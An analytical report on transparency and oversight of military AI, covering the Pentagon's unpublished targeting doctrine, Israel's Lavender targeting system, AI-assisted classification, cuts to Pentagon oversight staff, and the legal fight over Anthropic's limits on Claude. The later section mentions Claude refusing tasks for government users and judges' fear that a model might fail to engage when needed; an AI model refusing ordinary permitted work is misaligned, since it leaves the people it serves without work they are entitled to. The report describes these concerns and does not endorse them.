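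Deeks wants officials to practise "radical transparency" about how they intend to use AI, and cites the Pentagon's published directive on autonomous weapons as an example. But the directive, as Patel complains, gives no guidance on what counts as "appropriate" human judgement. A ministry could publish many documents like it and still tell the public little about its weapons.

Disclosure has sometimes worked. Deeks describes two cases in which public opposition led an agency to change its plans for AI. Patel writes that Congress made the government review important rulings of a secret surveillance court for release. Officials blacked out parts of them, but the public still learned how some surveillance programmes worked and whether agencies had obeyed the court. The Pentagon could likewise release the reasoning about human judgement in its senior reviews and black out the description of the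 weapon.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The US joint targeting doctrine describes how the armed forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the only public version dates from 2018. Neither the September 2024 update nor the revision the Pentagon quietly made in April 2026 is public.

According to a June Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV, a new chapter on the future of targeting says that a human "in the loop" currently initiates actions. It predicts a move to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of war and enemies' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

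A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The reply and the chapter could both be true, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter concerns the future. But the chapter's phrase "initiates actions" could mean anything from starting to track a truck to firing a missile at it. If it means firing the missile, the Pentagon expects some weapons to move from human approval of each attack to human supervision, which its autonomous-weapons directive already permits after the required reviews.

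The doctrine also warns that commanders remain responsible for what their forces attack, and that the military must avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It says clear ethical guidelines are necessary but doesn't provide them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the update followed a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames, and named new material on reducing civilian harm as one of its two key changes. The approval came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an Iranian school that killed an estimated 120 children, but Bloomberg said it was unclear whether the document drew any lessons from that war.

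Although the chapter doesn't authorise any particular weapon, it could influence which weapons the services ask for, because an officer writing a requirement for a new drone can cite it as the military's agreed direction. Joint Staff officers could presumably comment on drafts, but outside lawyers had no chance to ask what "initiates actions" covered before the Pentagon approved the text. Two months after the approval, they still had only the passages that Bloomberg quoted.

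Members of the public obtained some earlier editions of the doctrine through Freedom of Information Act requests. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) describes a proposed law that would let the defence secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that is sensitive but not classified. The secretary might then be able to refuse a request for the doctrine without classifying it.

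### Israel's rules in Gaza

Israel changed its targeting rules during the war in Gaza, and the public learned of it mainly through journalists. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence used there. Six intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told the outlets that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people still ordered and carried out the strikes.

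One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days. According to the officers, the army knew from a check of several hundred names that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. A reviewer who checked only whether a target was male would have caught very few of them.

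The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war, the army allowed strikes that it expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. For a senior commander, it sometimes accepted more than 100.

The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Soon afterwards, The Guardian reported on a video of a 2023 talk in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find new militants during the 2021 fighting in Gaza. He said people still made the decisions. The video is hard to reconcile with the army's denial that it used AI to identify militants, but it doesn't show how carefully officers checked names in the later war.

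In December 2024, The New York Times published stronger evidence about the limits on civilian deaths, based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. Its investigation found that on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack on Israel, the high command had authorised mid-ranking officers to approve strikes that each risked killing up to 20 civilians. Strikes that endangered more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior commanders. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit had rarely reached ten. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed after 7 October but said its forces had continued to act lawfully.

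The newspaper also found that the army had capped the number of civilians its strikes could endanger across Gaza at 500 a day. This would have allowed 25 strikes a day at the limit of 20 civilians per strike. Under a daily cap, someone has to keep a running total and sometimes refuse a strike because of what other units have already done. The army removed the cap after two days, and each officer could then approve strikes without regard to the total.

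A few commanders thus changed the outcome of thousands of later decisions with one order. It let more officers approve strikes, and fewer strikes had to go to somebody senior enough to question the policy. An officer who thought 20 deaths too many for one junior militant could reject such targets, but another officer could approve similar ones under the same rule. From November 2023 the army tightened some of its rules, and halved the limit for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. Israelis and their allies could not properly debate the original order until more than 14 months after the army issued it.

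### A classified annex and automated classification

The classified annex to NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, was due by 3 September, the same deadline as the new autonomous-weapons directive. The White House described the annex's subject only as "sensitive national security issues". The annex could contain harmless technical details, or it could specify which uses of AI need a human's approval.

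President Biden's memorandum of October 2024, which NSPM-11 replaced, also had a classified annex, partly about enemies' use of AI (White House, 2024). But his administration published a framework that banned some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny for others. EPIC objects that NSPM-11 provides no such framework. The new memorandum does order officials to write a policy on AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, but doesn't require them to publish it.

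The Biden memorandum required agencies to compile yearly lists of high-impact AI systems, and Patel had suggested publishing summaries of them. NSPM-11 cancelled that memorandum and its associated guidance, so Congress would now have to require the lists.

A public list of banned uses also helps people inside the government. An officer who receives a questionable order can point to the list, and her commander has to explain why it doesn't apply. If the rules are in an annex she can't read, the commander can claim the annex permits the order, and she has no way to check. An annex can't lawfully override an act of Congress, but many limits on military AI are policies, which an annex could change.

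The Pentagon is also preparing to use AI to help decide what is secret. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a 5 October memo from Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg. Within six months, the department will begin a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all original classification decisions, in which an official first determines that something is secret.

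The present arrangements work badly. Hundreds of officials can make these decisions, and an Air Force notice described frequent over-classification, high error rates and a paper backlog of about 140 million pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that automation could help. Software might find a 30-year-old test report that no longer needs protection but that people may not have time to read. But he warned that the system could misclassify information faster than people do, and he questioned the trial's short length.

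A single system will tend to make the same mistake everywhere, whereas hundreds of officials make different ones, so one may release a document that another would have withheld. If the system wrongly kept 1% of the backlog secret, the public would lose access to 1.4 million pages. Whoever wrote its rules could also affect far more documents than any one official can now. An instruction to treat every failed test of an autonomous weapon as secret might look like ordinary caution, but it would hide the reports most likely to make somebody object.

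The memo does not specify how much the AI will decide. If the "reference" only records what officials have chosen, the trial would mostly improve their record-keeping. If the software makes the choice and an official confirms it, the official may approve its suggestions as quickly as the Israeli officer approved names. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by recording every change to the system's rules and letting an inspector from outside the classification office read the record. It could also name an official for each decision who must defend it if someone appeals.

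### What could be public

Secrecy protects soldiers as well as officials. If an enemy knows that a drone won't attack within 200 metres of a hospital, he can park his rocket launchers there. If he knows that officers may accept five civilian deaths but not six, he knows how many civilians to keep nearby. Facts that are harmless alone can also become dangerous in combination. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that an official justified taking years of test reports offline by saying that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them. The concern is plausible because software can compare thousands of documents, more than any analyst would have time to read.

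Facts about who approves a weapon are much less useful to an enemy than facts about how the weapon works, so the need to keep information from an enemy doesn't justify hiding everything.

| Information | What an enemy could gain | Who could have it |
|---|---|---|
| Which posts can approve or waive | Almost nothing | The public |
| Yearly totals of reviews, refusals and waivers | Very little | The public |
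| What "AI initiates actions" means | Little, if the definition is general | The public |
| Yearly total of waived programmes | A little, if the number is very small | The public, or all members of the defence committees |
| Limits on expected civilian deaths | How many civilians to use as shields | The committees at once, the public after the war |
| How a weapon recognises targets | How to deceive it | Named people only |

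The Pentagon has already published the first item, in its 2023 directive, and part of the second, in its 2019 statement about senior reviews. Publishing the number of waivers would take little extra work, since the defence committees must now receive a notice of each one. A yearly total, such as four waivers in 2027, wouldn't identify the weapons. Monthly totals for each armed service might, if an analyst compared them with budgets and satellite pictures of test ranges. One annual figure for the whole Pentagon would therefore be safer.

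Limits on civilian deaths are the hardest targeting rules to justify publishing. Hamas could have exploited a published limit of 20, but people in Gaza learned within days that Israel was accepting many more civilian deaths than before. Without publishing the number, the army could at least have disclosed that it had given mid-ranking officers powers previously held by more senior ones. Israeli legislators could then have asked why.

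Yearly totals could also mislead, because the armed services need no waiver for a weapon they classify as exempt. The report would also need to include the number of exempt weapons, and somebody outside the armed services would have to check that those weapons qualified.

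## Lawyers, inspectors and testers inside the Pentagon

Even when officials keep a weapon secret from the public, some of their colleagues in the Pentagon are responsible for finding problems with it. These include the inspector general, who investigates the department; military lawyers, who advise on weapons and orders; and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has removed the inspector general and top military lawyers, and cut the testing office's civilian posts by about three-quarters.

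### What they can stop

| | Inspector general | Top lawyers of the armed services | Testing director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, with the Senate's consent |
| Who can remove them | The president, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons | The president, in practice often through the defence secretary | The president, who must tell Congress why |
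| Can they stop a weapon or an order? | No | No | They can hold up tests and full production of major weapons |

The testing director comes closest to having a veto. The director must approve the test plan before operational tests of a major weapon can begin, and must report the results to the defence secretary and Congress before full production can begin. But the secretary can still buy the weapon even if the report is damning.

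Military lawyers' only power is to give advice. US law forbids anyone in the Pentagon to interfere with their ability to give it independently, but doesn't stop the president from replacing them. A commander can ignore their advice, but a commander who was warned in writing that a strike would be a crime would find it hard to claim ignorance later.

The inspector general can demand documents, question staff and report to Congress. If he reports an especially serious problem to the defence secretary, the secretary must pass the report to Congress within seven days. The secretary can block an investigation that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence, so he could keep inspectors out of a secret drone programme, but several congressional committees would have to be told.

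### The inspector general

On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general across the government, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. The dismissal emails cited "changing priorities". Eight of them sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons. She didn't reinstate them, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again 30 days later.

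The law can only delay a dismissal. If the president obeys it, the thirty days might give an inspector time to finish a report or senators time to question him. Trump disobeyed it, and the inspectors still lost their jobs.

That month Hegseth told a meeting of generals that the Pentagon's complaints process had been "weaponized", and promised to end anonymous complaints. Frivolous complaints can damage a good officer's career, but an engineer who knows that a drone failed its tests may not report it if she has to give her name.

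The office kept some independence after Storch left. In December 2025, under an acting head, it published a report concluding that Hegseth had put American pilots at risk by sharing details of planned strikes on Yemen over Signal, a commercial messaging app. Hegseth called the report an exoneration and kept his job.

Platte Moring now holds the post. On 20 November 2026 his office announced an audit of how the Pentagon awards contracts, loans and investments, including those for drones and "super intelligence". The audit will check the controls against improper influence, according to the office's memo, quoted in RedState's *The Pentagon Has Flunked Nine Straight Audits* (2026). Democratic lawmakers had asked for the audit after The Washington Post reported that companies with ties to Trump's sons had secured $3.2 billion from the Pentagon.

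The audit could reveal that an official steered a drone contract to a friend, but it isn't designed to determine who controls the drones. Autonomous weapons also aren't among the seven main challenges that Moring's office chose for the 2027 fiscal year. ExecutiveGov's *DOW IG Names Top Seven Challenges for FY 2027* lists subjects such as fraud, accounting and deterring China. Moring's findings may soon get more attention, because Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027.

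### Military lawyers and civilian-harm staff

In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and sought a new one for the Navy, where the post was already vacant. He said the officers were not well suited to the job, and that he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and didn't act as "roadblocks".

A secretary may reasonably want lawyers who help him find a lawful way to do something. Overcautious legal advice can also lead to deaths, for example if it rules out a lawful strike. But Hegseth didn't publicly identify any bad advice from these officers, so their juniors couldn't tell what to avoid. A major asked to review a new autonomous weapon might conclude that approving it was the safest course.

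The Pentagon also agreed in September 2025 to lend the Justice Department up to 600 military lawyers as temporary immigration judges. Lawyers on loan are unavailable to advise commanders or review weapons.

The administration has also cut the staff who study how past strikes killed civilians and help commanders avoid repeating the mistakes. Lloyd Austin, the previous defence secretary, expanded this work in 2022, after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. In March 2025 The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon planned to close the office that ran the policy and the centre that trained and advised commanders. A statute required the centre, so the Pentagon couldn't lawfully abolish it without Congress, but it could reduce the staff. About 200 people had reportedly worked on civilian harm across the department, and press reports in 2026 indicated that most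 had gone. No official count appears to be public.

Hegseth has argued more broadly that overbearing rules of engagement tie soldiers' hands. But the civilian-harm staff gave commanders information, such as that a building on a target list had become a school, and could not forbid a strike. In April 2026 the Pentagon added material on reducing civilian harm to its targeting doctrine, but commanders now have fewer specialists to help them apply it.

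### The testing office

Congress created the testing office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. Congress added live-fire testing to the office's responsibilities in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle's performance, according to Defense News. In each case, the service that wanted the weapon had too much control over what others learned about it.

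On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop every function that the law didn't require, and cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 posts were filled, but a defence official told DefenseScoop at the time that the office had only 82 civilians, plus 12 military staff. Accounts agree that the number of civilian posts later rose to 45, just over a third of the original 126.

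Hegseth said the office's redundant work slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes a November 2025 speech in which he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." But an independent test doesn't have to delay a weapon. A soldier under drone attack may well prefer an imperfect jammer now to a perfect one in 2029. The Pentagon can issue the imperfect one and warn the soldier that it fails in heavy rain, but only if someone has discovered that fault.

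In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, examined the cuts at the testing office. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173 in a year. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, there are now 3.8 programmes for each civilian post, up from 2.1. According to GAO's staffing table, the land warfare unit shrank from 19 posts to five, while the units for cyber and for space and strategic weapons regained most of their posts.

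Staff told the auditors that they had to oversee programmes in fields they didn't know well, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Their colleagues had just lost their jobs, which may have influenced their view. The auditors didn't identify any faulty weapon that had been missed, though having fewer testers would also make one harder to find.

Several of the changes matter particularly for autonomous weapons. The reorganisation abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies. It also left fewer secure rooms for classified work, so testers cleared to read secret files might have trouble finding somewhere to read them. The Pentagon's fast-track purchasing route suits drones and software, which change quickly, but only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on it were on the oversight list in February 2026. Staff feared that the armed services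 might use this route to avoid tests required by law.

Hegseth's order also abolished the posts of the office's deputy directors, who had been senior executives roughly equal in rank to two-star generals. More junior staff took on the deputies' work alongside their own. A general eager to field a drone may find these staff easier to ignore.

Congress responded to the cuts by requiring the secretary, in the defence act for 2026, to request enough money for the office to do its job. Lawmakers also directed the office to explain within 60 days how the cuts had affected testing, but by May 2026 it had missed that deadline. In a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released in August, members of both armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and put the office's annual reports back online.

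Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* counts 25 years' worth of missing reports. The law still requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version that needs no special handling. POGO, a private watchdog group, has published copies of the reports, so removing them from the official site mainly makes them harder for legitimate readers to find. Withholding future reports would matter more, because outsiders would have no copies to publish.

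Amy Henninger became director in March 2026. By law, the president must choose the director "solely on the basis of fitness", according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*. GAO reported that, as of June 2026, the office was analysing its workforce and workload in response to a congressional inquiry.

### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the administration said was carrying drugs. By late September 2026 they had carried out about 70 such strikes and killed at least 234 people, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Rejects Trump's Rationale for Hiding Memo*. MarineLink's *Recent Changes in U.S. At-Sea Interdiction of Illicit Narcotics* gives a range from the 60s to 78 strikes. Although the campaign was not autonomous warfare, because people chose the targets, it shows how much military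 lawyers can do when a president wants to use force.

The Coast Guard used to stop suspected smugglers at sea as a matter of law enforcement. Killing a suspect who poses no immediate threat would normally be a crime. The administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would make cartel members lawful targets. Many legal experts reject this, partly because smuggling drugs is not an armed attack.

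NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior military lawyer at Southern Command, which covers Latin America, had objected before the strikes began because he feared they could amount to unlawful killings. More senior officials reportedly overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised such concerns. NBC's report relied on unnamed sources, so the details remain uncertain.

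The administration could also rely on a classified opinion supporting the strikes from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. Truthout's *Trump Judicial Nominee at Center of GOP Drama* dates the opinion to 5 September, three days after the first attack, though officials may have had drafts or spoken advice earlier. The Washington Post reported that the opinion also said personnel who took part would not face prosecution. An officer with doubts would then have less to fear from obeying, though she might not be allowed to read the opinion's reasoning.

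In a freedom-of-information case, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the administration's main grounds for keeping the opinion secret. He found that the military had adopted it as "working law", and ordered officials to give it to him by 14 October 2026 so that he could decide whether to release it. It was still classified in late November. Common Dreams' *Trump Condemned for 200+ Extrajudicial Killings After Yearlong Murder Spree at Sea* reports that some members of Congress have read the opinion, but that attempts to end the campaign through war powers resolutions have failed.

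The first attack on the boat left two survivors clinging to the wreckage, and a second strike killed them. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, who ordered the second strike, first asked his command's top lawyer for advice. Consulting a lawyer doesn't make a strike lawful, and the Pentagon's own law-of-war manual gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. The administration has defended the strike as lawful.

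It is hard to establish what happened to people who objected. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led Southern Command, announced in October 2025 that he would retire, about a year into a job that usually lasts three. News outlets reported that he had questioned the strikes. The Pentagon denied this, and he did not publicly give the strikes as his reason for leaving. There is no reliable public account of whether the command's lawyer suffered for his advice.

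T. Elliot Gaiser, who signed the Justice Department's opinion, has since been nominated as a federal judge. In November 2026, a senator blocked a committee vote on him, citing his lack of trial experience and Texas ties, not the strikes. A legal watchdog group has filed a professional complaint against him. A later government could also prosecute people who took part in the strikes. *How to Choose Which Military Members to Hold Accountable* (Maurer, 2026), by a retired military lawyer, discusses how it might choose whom to charge.

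### When a soldier must refuse

American troops must obey lawful orders and refuse plainly unlawful ones. Military law presumes that an order is lawful, so refusing one is risky.

| The order is | If she obeys | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | She commits no offence | A court-martial can convict her |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | She has a defence, unless she knew it was unlawful | She is safe if a judge later agrees with her |
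| Plainly unlawful | A court-martial can convict her | She has done her duty |

An order is plainly unlawful if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would know that it was illegal. After his troops murdered unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, Lieutenant William Calley said he had been following orders. His defence failed this test, and a court-martial convicted him of murder.

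The duty rarely covers doubts about a whole operation. In 1995 Michael New, an army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a deployment to Macedonia because he thought the deployment was illegal. A court-martial convicted him, and the appeal courts upheld the verdict, treating the legality of the order as a question for the judge.

The two attacks on 2 September fall on different sides of this line. Whether the first was lawful depends largely on whether an armed conflict existed, which a drone crew could hardly judge for itself. Anyone who could see two people clinging to wreckage had much better grounds to refuse the second. The operator of an autonomous weapon might have launched it an hour earlier and never seen the survivors. She would have been ordered to search an area for boats, which would look much more like the first case than the second.

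### The video

On 18 November 2025 six Democratic legislators, all former members of the armed forces or intelligence agencies, published a video telling serving personnel that they could refuse illegal orders. They didn't name a particular order. Trump called their conduct "seditious behavior, punishable by death". Hegseth argued that the video undermined military discipline.

The legislators described the law correctly but left out how narrow it is. A young soldier who took the video as permission to refuse any order she thought illegal could end up in prison. That would be a reason to explain the rule more fully, not to punish people for mentioning it.

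The Pentagon took action against only one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, because as a retired navy captain he was still subject to military law. Hegseth censured him and began proceedings that could have cut his retired rank and pension. Kelly sued in January 2026. Prosecutors sought criminal charges over the video, but a grand jury in Washington reportedly refused to indict the legislators.

On 12 February Judge Richard Leon blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly while the case continued. He found that punishing Kelly would probably violate his right to free speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Can’t Punish Mark Kelly for ‘Illegal Orders’ Video* (2026). The government appealed. At a hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges seemed likely to side with Kelly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026).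 The appeal was still pending in mid-September.

Leon's ruling relied heavily on Kelly's retired status. Courts let the military restrict the speech of serving personnel much more tightly, so an officer who gave her own unit the same reminder would have a weaker case.

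## Anthropic and the Pentagon: can a supplier refuse?

The Pentagon's leaders can replace its lawyers and inspectors or cut its testing office, but they can't dismiss the head of a company that sells it software. Such a company can refuse to sell or attach conditions to the sale. Anthropic, an American AI company, let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for most military work but not for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded permission for every lawful use. When Anthropic refused, Pete Hegseth excluded it from defence work as a risk to national security. One federal court has ruled that he acted illegally, and another has upheld the exclusion under a different law.

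### What Anthropic sold and what it withheld

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin describes the relationship in detail in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Three other AI companies received contracts with the same maximum value, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*.

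Claude is a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions and carry out tasks. If engineers connected such a model to sensors and weapons, it could do work that an operator does now. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit describes a possible use in which Claude identifies a target, determines that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike. Anthropic's terms forbade this use. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) points out that the terms did allow weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

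Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. A better model might remove that objection. The limit on surveillance was more a matter of principle, because Amodei thought AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If an agency lawfully held phone, travel and payment records on ten million people, 500 analysts would need more than 400 working days to spend ten minutes on each person. Software could read all the records far sooner under the same law.

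Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit. Lin found that the company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it. If a secret programme had put Claude in an autonomous weapon, Anthropic might never have found out.

### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

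Limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses of Claude would rule out very little for autonomous weapons. The laws of war apply, but only the Pentagon's own policy requires senior review, so it could put Claude in an autonomous weapon by following, changing or waiving that policy. Under Anthropic's terms, it would also have needed the agreement of someone at Anthropic, whom it couldn't dismiss.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, exchanged drafts from December to March. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. This is probably the Pentagon's best evidence that Anthropic wanted a role in operations, but it comes from a declaration Michael wrote for the lawsuit. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

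The Pentagon also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an overseas operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The executive had spoken to a software vendor working with the Pentagon. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, and Lin noted that Michael had not identified any attempt to stop it.

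Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar or limit the use of its products in defence work on security grounds. Or he might obtain Claude without Anthropic's limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which can force companies to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

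Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

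Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Michael. The under secretary for acquisition jointly recommended the designation that Lin later reviewed. Both under secretaries, who also sign the senior reviews that approve autonomous weapons, thus helped to exclude a company that wouldn't supply software for such weapons. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language anyway and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

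### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his opinion isn't strong evidence about how well the layer works.

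By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho. The full contracts do not appear to be public, but Hegseth's January order requires all of them to include the lawful-use term. He also told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. These companies therefore probably accepted the term in some form.

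A company could sign such a contract and still supply a model that declines certain requests. The Pentagon might tolerate this if the refusals were rare or if it could ask the company to remove them. Outsiders can't tell from the phrase "all lawful uses" how much a company has given up.

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two similar laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

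| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |
| Latest known step | Permanent injunction | Request for a rehearing, pending on 20 November |

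Lin first blocked the measures temporarily, with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order*. The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to a brief by Industry Trade Associations (2026). In August, Lin struck the measures down, finding that Anthropic was not a supply-chain risk as the law defines one, and that the law gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from dealing with the company on unrelated work. The Justice Department had already retreated from his announcement, telling Lin that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records.

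Lin also found the evidence weak. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government dropped the claim that the company had the access to do this, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its only remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had told the press. Lin ruled that Hegseth and Trump had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

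In April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears challenges under the other law, had refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation.

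Much of the case concerned the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic argued that the word covered only hostile acts, because Congress had put it after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority disagreed, holding that the law concerns what a supplier does to its product, not why. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

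He didn't need to find that Anthropic could access a model already in use. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), says the majority considered it enough that the company trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. Katsas feared that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" when the military needed it, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

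The fear is reasonable, but it is stated more strongly than the evidence supports. Katsas cited occasions when Claude had refused tasks for government users. Lin examined one, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also found that Anthropic couldn't update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software. It had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon would test before using. The Pentagon could reject a replacement that refused too much, but would then have to keep using an ageing model.

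At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rival models are black boxes too, so if unpredictability were enough, the Pentagon would have to exclude all of them. The ruling therefore also depends on the fact that Anthropic deliberately builds in refusals. But other companies also train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's "safety layer" might count as manipulation on the majority's reading, and the Pentagon could then designate OpenAI if the two had a dispute.

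Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented partly for this reason. She thought Congress had wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's best answer is that the law also requires the secretary to find that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is available. That safeguard offered little protection here, because the judges accepted Hegseth's finding that nothing milder would work.

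The courts also disagreed about free speech. The majority relied on the order of events, which Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon bought its products, and Amodei faced no reprisal when he published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when he rejected the contract term. Henderson didn't reach the free speech question because she had already concluded that the law did not allow the designation.

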